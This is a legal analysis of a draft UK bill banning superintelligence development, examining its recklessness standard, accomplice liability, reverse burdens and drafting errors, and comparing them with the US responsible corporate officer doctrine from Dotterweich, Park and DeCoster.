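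The intentional offence appears to cover some developers who have no interest in superintelligence. Under clause 7(2), activities designed to facilitate superintelligence include any designed to produce a material improvement in a precursor skill. Suppose a security company trains a model to break into its clients' networks unaided, so that the clients can repair the weaknesses. On the most natural reading of the clause, the company's engineers are guilty because they are intentionally doing something designed to improve a listed skill.

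Clause 7(3) rules out certain defences, but only to the intentional offence. A defendant charged with that offence could not argue that the work had benefits, that it was an adjunct to research for other purposes, or that it followed a voluntary code, which would include the safety frameworks that leading AI companies have written for themselves. A defendant charged with recklessness could still argue that a reasonable person would have thought the benefits worth the risk.

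Clause 9 separately forbids intentionally deploying or operating a superintelligent system. Clause 14 forbids intentionally working on an accelerant, and for today's AI companies it may matter more than the ban on superintelligence. Once the regulations were in place, a researcher who set out to automate AI research would be committing a crime whether or not the work came near superintelligence.

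Automated research counts under clause 14 only if the AI system materially influences the goals or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. This test is close to what the drafters of an American "skinny bill" would need. A company could avoid the clause by having a person approve the goals and methods before each stage. For precursor skills, the draft disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but it has no such wording for accelerants, so a manager who approved every stage without reading the plans might keep the whole project legal.

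The offences apply only to activities in the United Kingdom, but an activity counts if a substantial part of its technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place there. A training run on chips in Texas might therefore count if staff in London designed and managed it.

### How clause 8 defines recklessness

Suppose a laboratory trains a model to find and repair flaws in software, and the model also becomes much better at breaking into computers without human help. The researcher in charge was thinking only about repairs.

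The prosecution must first show a substantial risk that the work could develop superintelligence or facilitate its development. Clause 8(2) makes this much easier by requiring the court to presume a substantial risk if the work resulted in a material improvement in a precursor skill, or was materially connected with one. The laboratory's model has improved at hacking, so the presumption applies. The researcher may have had no way to foresee this, since the improvement appeared only after training.

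It is unclear whether a defendant can rebut the presumption in clause 8(2). The next subsection applies only "in the absence of evidence to the contrary", but clause 8(2) has no such words, so a court might conclude that its presumption is final. The court would be under pressure to decide otherwise, because a final presumption would stop a defendant facing life imprisonment from disputing part of the offence. The meaning of "material" is also uncertain. Clause 13 defines a material improvement as one that an expert would consider a meaningful increase in the skill, but that definition applies only for the purposes of clause 13.

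The prosecution must also show that the researcher either failed to give the risk due consideration or went ahead despite it. Either counts only if a reasonable person "possessing the same knowledge, expertise, and resources" would have acted differently. A senior scientist who has read the research on how coding ability carries over into hacking would have to meet a higher standard than a new graduate.

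Clause 8(3) gives the prosecution another way to prove reckless disregard. Ministers must prescribe precautions for developers, including filtering dangerous material out of training data and identifying harmless abilities that are likely to improve a precursor skill. If the laboratory skipped a prescribed precaution and the lapse was materially connected with the risk, that is sufficient proof unless there is evidence to the contrary. The researcher might show, for example, that the laboratory used a better filter than the prescribed one.

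The court must also consider how foreseeable the risk was, whether the defendant ignored warnings or test results, and any additional precautions. Precautions count only if they were meant to prevent superintelligence, not to manage it once it existed. A decision to stop training when hacking scores rose would help the researcher, but a secure data centre would not help much.

### A return to Caldwell

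English judges have defined recklessness in two ways. In *R v Caldwell* (1981), a man with a grudge against a hotel's owner got drunk and set fire to the building while guests were inside. He said he had been too drunk to think about the danger to them. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a person is reckless if they create an obvious risk and either recognise it or give it no thought.

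The *Caldwell* test produced some harsh results. In *Elliott v C* (1983), a court held that a 14-year-old girl with learning difficulties had been reckless when she set fire to a shed, although she would not have understood the risk even if she had thought about it. The House of Lords abandoned the test in *R v G* (2003). Two boys aged 11 and 12 had lit some newspapers behind a shop and left, expecting the fire to go out, but it caused about £1 million of damage. The Lords held that, to be reckless, a defendant must be aware of a risk and take it unreasonably. Lord Bingham thought that "stupidity or lack of imagination" should not expose anyone to conviction for a serious crime.

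Clause 8 is much closer to *Caldwell*. A researcher who never thought about the risk would be innocent under *R v G* and under the ordinary American meaning of recklessness. Under clause 8, the same researcher would be guilty if there was a substantial risk and a reasonable researcher with the same background would have considered it and stopped. *R v G* would not prevent this result, because it was an interpretation of the Criminal Damage Act 1971, and Parliament can define recklessness differently in another statute.

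The clause is fairer than *Caldwell* in that its reasonable person shares the defendant's knowledge and expertise, so the girl in the shed would have had a better chance of acquittal under it. But it is also stricter. *Caldwell* arguably left room to acquit someone who had thought about the risk and wrongly concluded that there was none. Under clause 8, a researcher who dismissed the risk after five minutes' thought might not have given it "due consideration".

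There is a reasonable case for punishing thoughtlessness here. Unlike the defendants in *R v G*, who were children, AI developers are professionals who know that experts have warned about their work. A test based on awareness would also give laboratories a reason not to look for risks, and clause 8 avoids this problem.

The difficulty with Clause 8 is the maximum sentence for the reckless offence. English law already allows life imprisonment for some people who did not notice a risk. In *R v Adomako* (1994), an anaesthetist failed to see that a patient's breathing tube had come loose, the patient died, and the House of Lords upheld his conviction for manslaughter by gross negligence. But that offence requires a death and negligence that the jury finds bad enough to be criminal, and Clause 8 requires neither. A lower maximum for the reckless offence would answer most of this objection.

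### Penalties

| Conduct | Mental state or excuse | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Developing superintelligence or facilitating it (clause 7) | Intention or reckless disregard | Life for an individual; for a company, the greater of £18 million and 10% of worldwide turnover |
| Deploying or operating superintelligence (clause 9) | Intention | The same |
| Working on an accelerant (clause 14) | Intention | The same |
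| Concealing information from regulators (clause 19) | Intention to conceal | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |
| Obstructing inspectors (clause 30) | Intention, without reasonable excuse | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |
| Disobeying an inspector's requirement, a notice or an emergency direction (clause 30) | No reasonable excuse | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |
| Neglecting prescribed precautions (clause 13) | No reasonable excuse | A fine, which ministers would set |
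| Neglecting monitoring duties (clause 12) | No reasonable excuse | A proportionate civil penalty |

The £18 million figure applies only to companies with turnover below £180 million, including start-ups with no sales yet. For larger developers, the maximum fine is 10% of turnover. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so if the law had been in force and Alphabet had committed the offence in 2025, the maximum fine would have been about $35 billion. A court could add up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the offence continued, which for Alphabet is about $48 million a day, or $17.5 billion over a year.

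ControlAI's draft bases the maximum fine on the turnover of the convicted "person", which may be only one company in a group. DeepMind, Alphabet's London laboratory, reported turnover of £826 million for 2020, mostly from work for other Alphabet companies. At 10% of that turnover, the maximum fine would be about £83 million. The Online Safety Act 2023 uses the same figures of £18 million and 10%, but lets the regulator count the whole group's revenue when it holds related companies jointly liable. The draft has no such provision, so prosecutors who wanted a fine based on Alphabet's revenue would have to convict Alphabet itself, perhaps by showing that it directed the work in London.

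After a conviction for developing or deploying superintelligence, the court must also order the forfeiture of relevant model weights, data, code, research records and hardware. It must then order their destruction, unless investigators need them as evidence. Losing them could cost a developer more than the fine, especially if the hardware is a new data centre. The draft makes no exception for property that belongs to someone else, such as a cloud company that rented out the chips without knowing how its customer would use them.

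### Everyone "wholly or partly responsible"

Clause 22 extends liability from companies to individuals. It treats anyone "wholly or partly responsible" for another person's offence as having committed it too ("person" includes a company). The same applies to anyone who participates in activities that "constitute or contribute to" the offence. For example, an engineer who maintained the cooling system during an illegal training run has participated in an activity that contributed to it. The clause doesn't require the individual to be senior or to have known about the offence.

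Ordinary English law on accomplices is much narrower. Since *R v Jogee* (2016), the prosecution has had to prove that an accomplice intended to assist or encourage the crime. Under clause 22, an individual's state of mind matters mainly to the defence, which requires the individual to show three things:

- they had no intention of taking part in activities that would or might amount or contribute to an offence;
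- they could not reasonably have known that they were doing so; and
- they took all reasonable steps to make sure that they were not.

The defence is hard to use because the word "and" means a defendant must meet every condition. The cooling engineer could easily meet the first condition and probably the second, but an engineer who never suspected anything would have had no reason to take steps to check, and so could fail the third. The word "might" also narrows the defence. A safety tester who worried that a project could be illegal, and stayed to make it safer, would struggle to show that they could not have known it might be illegal.

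Clause 22 also requires that somebody else committed an offence, which can be difficult to prove against a large company. English law has traditionally attributed a crime to a company only if someone who counts as its "directing mind" had the required mental state. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords held that a supermarket manager was too junior to count. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 widened the rule to senior managers for economic crimes, and the Crime and Policing Bill of 2025 proposed doing so for all offences. Clause 8 reduces the problem for AI, since a company may be reckless if its leaders never considered the risk.

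### Consent, connivance or neglect

British statutes usually treat managers differently. Under section 37 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, if a company commits an offence with the "consent or connivance" of a director, manager or similar officer, or because of that officer's neglect, the officer is also guilty. An officer consents by agreeing to the conduct while knowing the important facts, connives by knowing about it and letting it continue, and neglects a duty by failing to do something the job required, such as following up an obvious warning.

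This formula protects junior staff. In *R v Boal* (1992), inspectors found serious breaches of fire safety law at Foyles, a London bookshop, while its assistant general manager was temporarily in charge. The Court of Appeal quashed his convictions because "manager" meant somebody with real power over the company's policy, and he only ran the shop from day to day. Under clause 22, he would have been at least "partly responsible".

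Under the ordinary formula, the prosecution also has to prove consent, connivance or neglect, whereas clause 22 requires the individual to prove innocence. Parliament omits neglect for some serious crimes. The Bribery Act 2010, which carries up to ten years in prison, requires a senior officer's consent or connivance. The Biological Weapons Act 1974 includes neglect and carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. ControlAI could therefore have used the ordinary formula, with neglect included, and still followed British practice on weapons. The formula would not cover researchers below management level, but clause 7 already covers those who act intentionally or recklessly themselves.

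Rank does not affect guilt under clause 22, so a chief executive who ordered an illegal run and a technician who helped with it would face the same maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Clause 17 therefore requires the judge to consider the offender's role, degree of control, and whether they had "executive or senior decision-making authority" when setting the sentence, along with any precautions they took and any cooperation with investigators. Senior authority covers directors and people with a significant part in managing the work, so the head of a large training team could qualify without a seat on the board. Weighing these factors should spare most technicians a long sentence, though they would still have a conviction for one of the gravest offences in English law.

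### The presumption of innocence

A law that makes defendants prove part of their innocence creates a reverse burden of proof. The defendant normally must meet the civil standard, the balance of probabilities. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which British courts apply under the Human Rights Act 1998, guarantees the presumption of innocence but allows reverse burdens within reasonable limits.

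In *R v Lambert* (2001), police had caught the defendant, Lambert, carrying two kilograms of cocaine in a bag. He said he had not known that the bag contained drugs, and the statute required him to prove his ignorance. The maximum sentence was life. Most of the judges in the House of Lords thought that the Human Rights Act required courts to read the statute as imposing only an evidential burden. The defendant would have to point to some evidence that he did not know, and the prosecution would then have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he did. The decision did not help Lambert, because his trial had taken place before the Act came into force.

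In *Sheldrake v DPP* (2004), by contrast, the House of Lords left the full burden of proof on the defendant. Sheldrake was drunk in charge of a parked car, and the law gave him a defence if he could prove that there was no likelihood of his driving it. The Lords upheld this burden because he knew better than anyone whether he was going to drive, and because the maximum sentence was three months. In a terrorism appeal decided at the same time, about membership of a banned organisation, they reduced the burden to an evidential one because the offence carried a maximum sentence of ten years and could have caught people who had done nothing blameworthy.

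Clause 22 looks much more like *Lambert* and the terrorism appeal than like *Sheldrake*. The maximum sentence is life, the clause covers much ordinary work, and defendants must prove that they were not to blame. Prosecutors could reply that only defendants know what steps they took. The Court of Appeal accepted a similar argument about an employer's duty to keep people safe in *R v Davies* (2002), but it stressed that the employer faced only a fine. A court would very probably reduce the burden in clause 22 to an evidential one.

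That would help defendants less than it seems, because the defence has three conditions and the prosecution would only have to disprove one. If the prosecution proved beyond reasonable doubt that the cooling engineer had skipped one reasonable check, the engineer would still be guilty.

The Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 offers a better model. Under that Act, a person accused of possessing a nuclear weapon, which also carries a life sentence, has a defence if they did not know and had no reason to believe that the object was a nuclear weapon. The Act expressly requires the defendant only to raise the issue with sufficient evidence. ControlAI could copy that wording and remove the separate requirement to take all reasonable steps.

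### Cross-references that point to the wrong place

Several of the draft's references to other provisions are wrong.

| Clause | What it cites | What it should cite |
|---|---|---|
| 6(3) | Clause 6(3), which is itself | Clause 6(2) |
| 6(5) | Clause 6(5), which is itself | Clause 6(4) |
| 17(5) | Section 250 of the Companies Act 2006, for "shadow director" | Section 251 |
| 18 and 25(2) | Clause 14(1) | Clause 14, which has no subsections |
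| 20(1) | Clause 13(7) | Clause 13(9) |
| 34(3) | Clause 36 | Clause 35(8) |

The two incorrect references in clause 6 probably have the same cause. Paragraph (c) of the clause's first subsection reads like a separate subsection, and both references would be correct if it were numbered as one.

Most of these slips are harmless, but the one in clause 20 removes a penalty. Clause 13(9) makes it an offence to neglect the prescribed precautions, but clause 20 attaches the fine to clause 13(7), which only sets out when the minister must review an assessment. The House of Lords confirmed in *Inco Europe v First Choice Distribution* (2000) that judges can correct an obvious drafting mistake, but added that they might hesitate to do so in a penal statute.

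The error in clause 6(5) could let a minister make a new field of research punishable by life imprisonment without a vote in Parliament. The clause is evidently meant to require both Houses to approve any addition to the list of accelerants. Read literally, it doesn't apply to additions, so they would fall under the draft's default procedure, in which regulations stand unless Parliament votes them down.

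Clause 24 has a similar problem. It requires the government to protect whistleblowers and to give those who act in good faith immunity from prosecution "under this Part". The clause is in Part 4, which deals with enforcement, while the offences of developing superintelligence and automating AI research are in Parts 2 and 3. A researcher who reported an illegal project they had worked on would be sure of immunity only for lesser offences such as concealing information. The draft also provides for a scheme to encourage developers to report their own accidents, but the minister would have six months after the bill became law to set it up, while the offences would take effect after three months.

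## Dotterweich, Park and the responsible corporate officer doctrine

ControlAI's draft would make anyone even partly responsible for an illegal project guilty, whatever their rank. American courts apply a narrower rule to managers, called the responsible corporate officer doctrine. A manager who had the authority to prevent or correct a company's violation, and failed to do so, is guilty of it even if they didn't take part or know about it. The Supreme Court built the doctrine on two cases, Dotterweich, about faulty medicines, and Park, about rodents in a food warehouse. Neither defendant went to prison. Some later defendants did, and courts have not settled whether the Constitution allows imprisoning a manager who took reasonable care.

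### Crimes that need no guilty mind

Courts accept a weak mental-state requirement, or none, for public welfare offences such as selling adulterated milk. Legislatures created many of these offences from the late nineteenth century on, as people came to depend on food and medicine from distant companies whose methods they could not check.

In *United States v. Balint* (1922), prosecutors charged the defendants with selling opium and coca products without the order form that federal law required. The defendants objected that the indictment did not allege that they knew what they were selling. The Supreme Court allowed the prosecution. Chief Justice William Howard Taft reasoned that Congress had weighed the injustice of punishing an innocent seller against the danger to innocent buyers, and had chosen to protect the buyers. The maximum sentence was five years.

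Thirty years later, in *Morissette v. United States* (1952), the Court refused to extend that reasoning to theft. Joseph Morissette, a scrap dealer, went deer hunting on an Air Force bombing range in Michigan, took some rusting practice bombs and made $84 from them. The trial judge would not let the jury consider his claim that he thought the Air Force had abandoned them. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that theft had always required a guilty mind, and that Congress had not changed this merely by not mentioning intent. He distinguished public welfare offences partly because their penalties were usually small and a conviction did no grave damage to a person's reputation.

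In *Staples* (1994), a machine-gun case, the Court used Jackson's description of public welfare offences to limit the category. It thought the description hardly fitted a crime with a ten-year maximum, and suggested that a felony might be incompatible with the idea of a public welfare offence. It did not adopt a firm rule, which would have been hard to reconcile with the five-year penalty in *Balint*. Judges therefore consider both how dangerous the regulated thing is and how severe the penalty is.

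The first point would favor a ban on superintelligence. The Court in *Staples* stressed that millions of Americans innocently own guns. By contrast, hardly anyone could train one of the world's most powerful AI systems without expecting government scrutiny. The second point would weigh against the ban, because the 20-year maximum in S. 5493 is twice the one in *Staples*.

### Joseph Dotterweich and the two bottles

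The doctrine dates from the Supreme Court's *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of Buffalo Pharmacal, which bought medicines from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them to customers. The case concerned two shipments, a bottle of cascara, a laxative, with a misleading label and a bottle of substandard digitalis tablets, a heart medicine. *USA v. Dotterweich*, a case summary by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, notes that Dotterweich had no personal connection with either shipment. He had only told his staff to fill the orders physicians sent in.

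The jury could not agree about the company but convicted its president on three counts. The judge fined him $500 on each, suspended payment of two of the fines, and put him on probation for 60 days.

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 made it a misdemeanor for "any person" to ship adulterated or misbranded drugs. An appeals court held that only the company could be guilty, unless it was a front for its owner. The Supreme Court disagreed, five to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter pointed out that a company can act only through people, and that fines on companies alone would amount to what a congressional committee had called a "license fee" for illegitimate business. He wrote that everyone who had "a responsible share" in the illegal shipment was guilty. He declined to say which employees that covered, because he thought any definition would be treacherous, and left the matter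 to the good sense of prosecutors, judges and juries.

Justice Frank Murphy, who wrote for the four dissenters, found no evidence of personal guilt and thought only Congress could decide to punish an officer without it. He argued that Congress knew how to do so, because other statutes expressly named corporate officers. Congress had also deleted a clause on officers from early versions of the 1938 Act. Frankfurter replied that Congress had meant the new Act to be tougher than the 1906 law it replaced, under which courts had already convicted officers.

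Murphy had the stronger argument about the text. Even the deleted clause would have covered only officers who "authorized, ordered, or did" the illegal acts, so the Court gave prosecutors a wider rule than the one Congress had considered and dropped.

### John Park and the Baltimore warehouse

The next case, *United States v. Park* (1975), concerned a much larger company. As Chief Justice Warren Burger recounted, Acme Markets had about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to its president, John Park, about signs of rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971, inspectors spent 12 days in the Baltimore warehouse and found rat and mouse droppings and a bale of Jello with a hole chewed in it. When the agency wrote to Park again, he asked the company's head of legal affairs, who told him that the Baltimore manager was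 dealing with the problem. In March 1972 the inspectors found the warehouse cleaner, but rodents were still contaminating the food.

Acme pleaded guilty and Park went to trial. He testified that he had assigned sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and did not believe he could have done anything more constructive. Under cross-examination, he conceded that almost the same people oversaw sanitation in both cities and that the system was not working perfectly. The jury convicted him on five counts and the judge fined him $50 on each.

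An appeals court ordered a new trial because the jury had not had to find any "wrongful action" by Park, such as gross negligence. By six votes to three, the Supreme Court restored the conviction. Burger's opinion requires the prosecution to prove three things:

1. the company violated the Act;
2. the defendant's position carried the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or to correct it promptly; and
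3. the defendant failed to do so.

The company's bylaws gave Park general supervision of its affairs, which was strong evidence for the second element. But a job title alone is not enough. Burger recognised that juries may want more than bylaws before they convict, so he approved the use of the 1970 letter as evidence, which showed that Park had reason to doubt his subordinates before the trouble in Baltimore. The prosecution did not have to prove that Park knew about the rodents, but its case would have been much weaker without the letters.

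Justice Potter Stewart dissented, joined by Thurgood Marshall and Lewis Powell. He accepted the standard in Burger's opinion, which he read as negligence, but objected that the trial judge had not explained it to the jury. The judge had told the jurors to decide whether Park had "a position of authority and responsibility in the situation". Stewart thought this amounted to telling them to find Park guilty if they thought he was guilty. He also warned that the same loose instruction could lead to a much heavier sentence, because a second offence under the Act was a felony carrying up to three years in prison, even without intent to deceive.

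### The impossibility defence

According to Burger, the Act does not require what is "objectively impossible". Officers who say they were powerless must produce some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that they had the power to prevent or correct the violation. But Burger also wrote that even if nobody could control daily conditions in 874 shops, that did not mean a president could not keep 16 warehouses reasonably clean.

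Lower courts have also been strict about the impossibility defense. In *United States v. Y. Hata & Co.* (1976), birds had been getting into a Hawaiian wholesaler's warehouse and eating the rice. The defendants tried several remedies before deciding to enclose the food in a large wire cage. An appeals court upheld their convictions because they could have built the cage earlier.

Taking reasonable care falls far short of doing everything possible. Suppose a grocery president hires a good pest-control firm, orders monthly inspections and replaces managers who do poorly in them. Rats get in between two inspections, and a daily inspection would have caught them. The president is innocent if *Park* requires negligence, because sensible grocers do not inspect every warehouse every day, but guilty if it imposes strict liability with an exception for violations that were impossible to prevent.

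Burger's opinion supports both readings. He wrote that the Act punishes "neglect where the law requires care", which sounds like negligence, but he also wrote of "the highest standard of foresight and vigilance". According to a footnote, the Senate voted in 1948 to limit the crime to willful or grossly negligent violations, but negotiators from the two chambers removed the change. Congress evidently did not want to require gross negligence, but the episode doesn't show whether it wanted to require ordinary negligence.

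### From small fines to prison

The uncertainty mattered less when judges usually imposed only fines, although they sent a few defendants to prison even when the doctrine was new. In *United States v. Greenbaum* (1943), an appeals court upheld a three-month prison sentence for a company president over a shipment of bad eggs.

The Purdue case showed that a misdemeanor could bring heavy penalties even without prison. In 2007 a company in the Purdue group pleaded guilty to a felony, misbranding the painkiller OxyContin with intent to defraud or mislead, because some of its staff had marketed the drug as less addictive than its rivals. Three executives, Michael Friedman, Howard Udell and Paul Goldenheim, pleaded guilty to misdemeanor misbranding as responsible officers, without admitting that they knew about the false marketing. Together they paid $34.5 million, and they received probation and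 community service.

The health department then barred them from taking part in federal health programmes for 20 years, later reduced to 12, which made it very hard for them to work in the drug industry. In *Friedman v. Sebelius* (2012), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the department could exclude them under a statute covering misdemeanors "relating to fraud". The court considered the facts behind the conviction as well as the legal definition of the crime. But it sent the case back because the department had not properly explained why it chose 12 years when the statute's normal period was three.

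In the Synthes case, four executives pleaded guilty to the misdemeanor and in 2011 received prison sentences of between five and nine months. Synthes, a medical device maker, and its subsidiary Norian had promoted a bone cement for spinal surgery that the FDA had not approved, and had arranged for surgeons to try it on patients. Three patients died during operations. One of the executives, Thomas Higgins, had helped decide to go ahead with the unauthorised trials, so the case is poor evidence of how courts would treat a manager who was merely in charge.

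### DeCoster: three months in jail, three opinions

*United States v. DeCoster* (2016), a case from Iowa, was a better test of the doctrine. Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, a company with about five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. According to Judge Diana Murphy's opinion, tests of the hens and barns had found salmonella increasingly often since 2006. Before July 2010, the company tested its eggs only once, after an outbreak at a Minnesota restaurant, and did not divert any from sale. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that contaminated eggs made about 56,000 Americans ill in 2010. Inspectors found live rodents and frogs near the hens, and manure piled to the rafters of one building.

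Employees had also bribed a federal inspector and falsified records. The company pleaded guilty to two felonies and a misdemeanor, and each DeCoster pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor. Prosecutors accepted that neither man had known the eggs were contaminated. The judge fined each man $100,000 and sentenced each to three months in prison.

The DeCosters appealed, relying mainly on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the federal government from taking a person's liberty without due process of law. Courts read this as limiting what a legislature can punish as well as how trials must proceed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported them. According to its *United States v. DeCoster*, the Chamber accepted in its brief that the Supreme Court had allowed fines for responsible officers, but argued that due process ruled out prison for a strict-liability offence. Each of the three appeal judges wrote an opinion.

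| Judge | Must the prosecution prove negligence? | Were the DeCosters negligent? | Was prison constitutional? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diana Murphy | No guilty mind is required, but the officer must have failed to prevent the violation | Yes | Yes |
| Raymond Gruender | Yes | Yes | Yes, because they were negligent |
| Arlen Beam | Prison requires some form of guilty mind | Not proved | No |

Murphy held that the DeCosters were liable for their own failure to fix conditions that they knew about and controlled, not vicariously liable for their employees' crimes. Under vicarious liability, one person answers for another's conduct because of their relationship, as an employer often does in a civil case. She added that due process allows a public welfare offence that requires no guilty mind if Congress intended to create one, the penalty is "relatively small" and a conviction does little damage to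 the defendant's reputation. Her court had already decided that a one-year maximum sentence was relatively small.

Gruender agreed with the outcome but thought *Park* itself required negligence. He relied on Burger's language about neglect, on Stewart's reading of it, which the *Park* majority had not disputed, and on the need to avoid a constitutional problem. Several courts had held that nobody may be imprisoned on vicarious liability alone. In *Lady J. Lingerie v. City of Jacksonville* (1999), for example, a federal appeals court rejected prison terms for the owners and managers of adult clubs because the terms were based only on a "responsible relation" to the violation.

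Beam, who dissented, considered the DeCosters almost blameless. Nobody at the company had known the eggs were contaminated, the rule requiring egg tests had taken effect only in July 2010, and the company had recalled hundreds of millions of eggs once the FDA raised the alarm. He noted that neither Dotterweich nor Park had gone to prison, and thought *Greenbaum* was wrong in light of later cases such as *Staples*.

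The facts Beam cited show that the DeCosters lacked knowledge, but not that they took care. A company whose barns keep testing positive for salmonella has good reason to test its eggs, whether or not a regulation requires it. Beam's objection to the procedure was stronger. The DeCosters pleaded guilty to an offence whose wording does not mention negligence, and the sentencing judge then found on the balance of probabilities that they had been negligent. They had agreed to let the judge find the facts this way, but if negligence is an element of the crime, defendants who go to trial are entitled to have a jury decide it beyond reasonable doubt.

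Only Murphy thought a court could imprison an officer without proof of a guilty mind, and even she relied on the DeCosters' negligence. The decision therefore supports short prison terms for negligent managers but leaves open whether careful ones can be imprisoned. In September 2016 the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court for Iowa and six other states, refused to rehear the case, although three of its judges wanted to. The Supreme Court declined to take it in May 2017.

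### Is it fair to convict the person in charge?

Defenders of the doctrine usually argue that senior managers have the most control over violations. A warehouse worker can sweep up droppings, but only a senior manager can close the warehouse or triple the cleaning budget. Critics can reply that a manager may have the power to stop a violation without having any reason to suspect it. The president of a company with 36,000 employees has power over thousands of things that might go wrong. This is a good defence for a manager who received no warning, but Park and the DeCosters had received several.

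Frankfurter relied more on the helplessness of the public. Customers cannot test their own heart tablets, so he thought it fairer to put the risk on people who could at least find out whether the tablets were sound. Critics can accept this and still say that the company should bear the risk, through civil penalties and compensation. But a company may treat those payments as a cost of doing business. Frankfurter wrote that the jury in Dotterweich's case might have wanted the responsible individual to suffer, instead of just adding to the company's costs. He also listed other possible reasons for the verdict, and thought the true reason did not matter.

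The doctrine also makes it harder for executives to avoid liability through ignorance. Those who never set up any way for bad news to reach them escape even the willful blindness rule, but they can be convicted under the doctrine. A negligence standard would cover them too, so this argument does not justify convicting a manager who set up a sensible reporting system that failed.

The main objection is that the doctrine punishes people who have done nothing wrong. In his *Dotterweich* dissent, Justice Murphy called it a fundamental principle that "guilt is personal". Judge Murphy answered in *DeCoster* that an officer is guilty of failing to use their own authority. This answer is convincing if the officer could reasonably have been expected to use that authority, but much less so if the only question is whether prevention was physically possible. The objection is therefore mostly an argument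 for requiring negligence and telling juries that it is required.

Critics also fear scapegoating. After a disaster, prosecutors and the public want a recognisable defendant, and the doctrine lets prosecutors convict the person at the top without finding out who made the fatal decision. It can also let a well-connected executive escape with a light penalty. The Purdue pleas did not establish what the three men had known, and no trial tested the evidence. In 2011 the FDA published criteria for recommending such prosecutions, including harm to the public, ignored warnings and how obvious the violation was. Those criteria help, but they do not bind prosecutors, so they do not fully answer Justice Murphy's complaint in 1943 that liberty should not depend on the good sense of officials.

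Finally, fear of prison may make managers too cautious. The Washington Legal Foundation, a business-friendly law group, called the sentences in the egg case "draconian" in *WLF Asks Federal Appeals Court to Rein In “Responsible Corporate Officer” Doctrine* (2015), and feared that the FDA saw them as a model. Capable people might refuse jobs in risky industries, or spend their time on paperwork that would look good in court. How much this matters depends on what the law forbids. Nobody loses much if a grocer cleans a warehouse too often. If fear of prison kept executives at an AI company well away from a banned training run, the law would be working as intended, but the law would do real harm if the same fear stopped them from training a permitted model for medical research.

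### The 2025 order against overcriminalization

Federal policy has turned against strict liability. In May 2025, President Donald Trump signed *Executive Order 14294* (2025), "Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations", which states that federal regulations run to more than 175,000 pages and that nobody knows how many crimes they contain. The order discourages criminal enforcement of regulations in general. It reserves prosecution mainly for people who knew their conduct was unlawful, and tells agencies to consider civil or administrative penalties for strict-liability offences instead. Agencies must publish lists of the regulations they can enforce criminally. New criminally enforceable regulations should specify the mental state required for each element of the offence, and any that impose strict liability must undergo extra White House review.

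The order applies less directly to the *Park* doctrine than its tone suggests, because it defines a criminal regulatory offence as a regulation enforceable by a criminal penalty, and the ban on shipping adulterated food is in a statute. Its general statement that strict liability is "disfavored" may still influence prosecutors. Covington's *DOJ White Collar Enforcement Six Months Into the Trump Administration* (2025) called it unclear whether the Justice Department would keep bringing strict-liability misdemeanor cases under the food and drug law, even though a department memorandum had listed violations of that law among its priorities.

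Later policy has followed the order closely. The Environmental Protection Agency announced in July 2025 that it would weigh the harm or risk, the possible gain and other factors before referring a case to prosecutors, according to Liskow's *EPA and Other Agencies Publish Guidance on Referrals for Potential Criminal Enforcement*. In a report of 28 April 2026, the Department of Justice also adopted the harm and gain factors, along with the defendant's specialist knowledge or licence and evidence that they knew the conduct was unlawful. The department listed only 62 regulatory offences of its own, because it mostly enforces crimes enacted by Congress.

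Three days later, a grand jury in Puerto Rico indicted a waste company and two individuals under the Clean Air Act. Reed Smith's *Clean Air Act Charges Highlight DOJ Enforcement and Self Reporting Risks* reports that the defendants allegedly moved their incinerator's operations to weekends and holidays after an inspector told them about violations there. If that is true, they knew they were breaking the law, so the case does not show whether the department would still prosecute a manager who was merely careless.

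The order would affect only part of an AI ban. Crimes that Congress wrote into the statute would fall outside the order's definition, but rules written by a new Department of Artificial Intelligence could fall within it. The order also exempts laws and regulations on national security or defence, and an administration that wanted to enforce a ban on superintelligence could readily put the ban in that category. Even where the order applies, it creates no rights that defendants could enforce in court. A later president could also revoke it.

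On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice issued guidance for prosecutors on judging compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. The department now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, which is far broader than either bill's definition of superintelligence. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the department does not intend to be a "general regulator" of AI. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the guidance tells prosecutors to ask whether a company's records reliably show what its AI system did and the human instructions, decisions and warnings around its use.

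The guidance creates no new legal duties and concerns companies more than their officers. But to show that an executive had authority over a training run and failed to use it, a prosecutor would need the same records of who gave instructions and who received warnings.

### Must Congress write the doctrine into an AI ban?

In *Dotterweich*, the words "any person" were enough to make officers liable, but a drafter would be unwise to count on that result today. In *Meyer v. Holley* (2003), a civil housing discrimination case, the Supreme Court refused to make a company's owner personally liable for a salesman's conduct. It described *Dotterweich* and *Park* as cases in which Congress had intended an unusually strict rule. An AI ban that did not mention officers would invite years of litigation over whether Congress had intended the same rule. Some later statutes, such as the Clean Water Act,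 avoid this problem by naming responsible corporate officers.

S. 5493 presents a further difficulty because its criminal penalties require recklessness, which an officer's authority does not prove. A federal appeals court made a similar point in *United States v. MacDonald & Watson Waste Oil* (1991), where the crime was knowingly sending hazardous waste to a site without the right permit. The trial judge had told the jury it could find that the company's president had the required knowledge if he was a responsible officer who believed that earlier illegal shipments had occurred. The appeals court threw out his conviction because the statute required actual knowledge, which prosecutors could prove with circumstantial evidence but not with his position alone.

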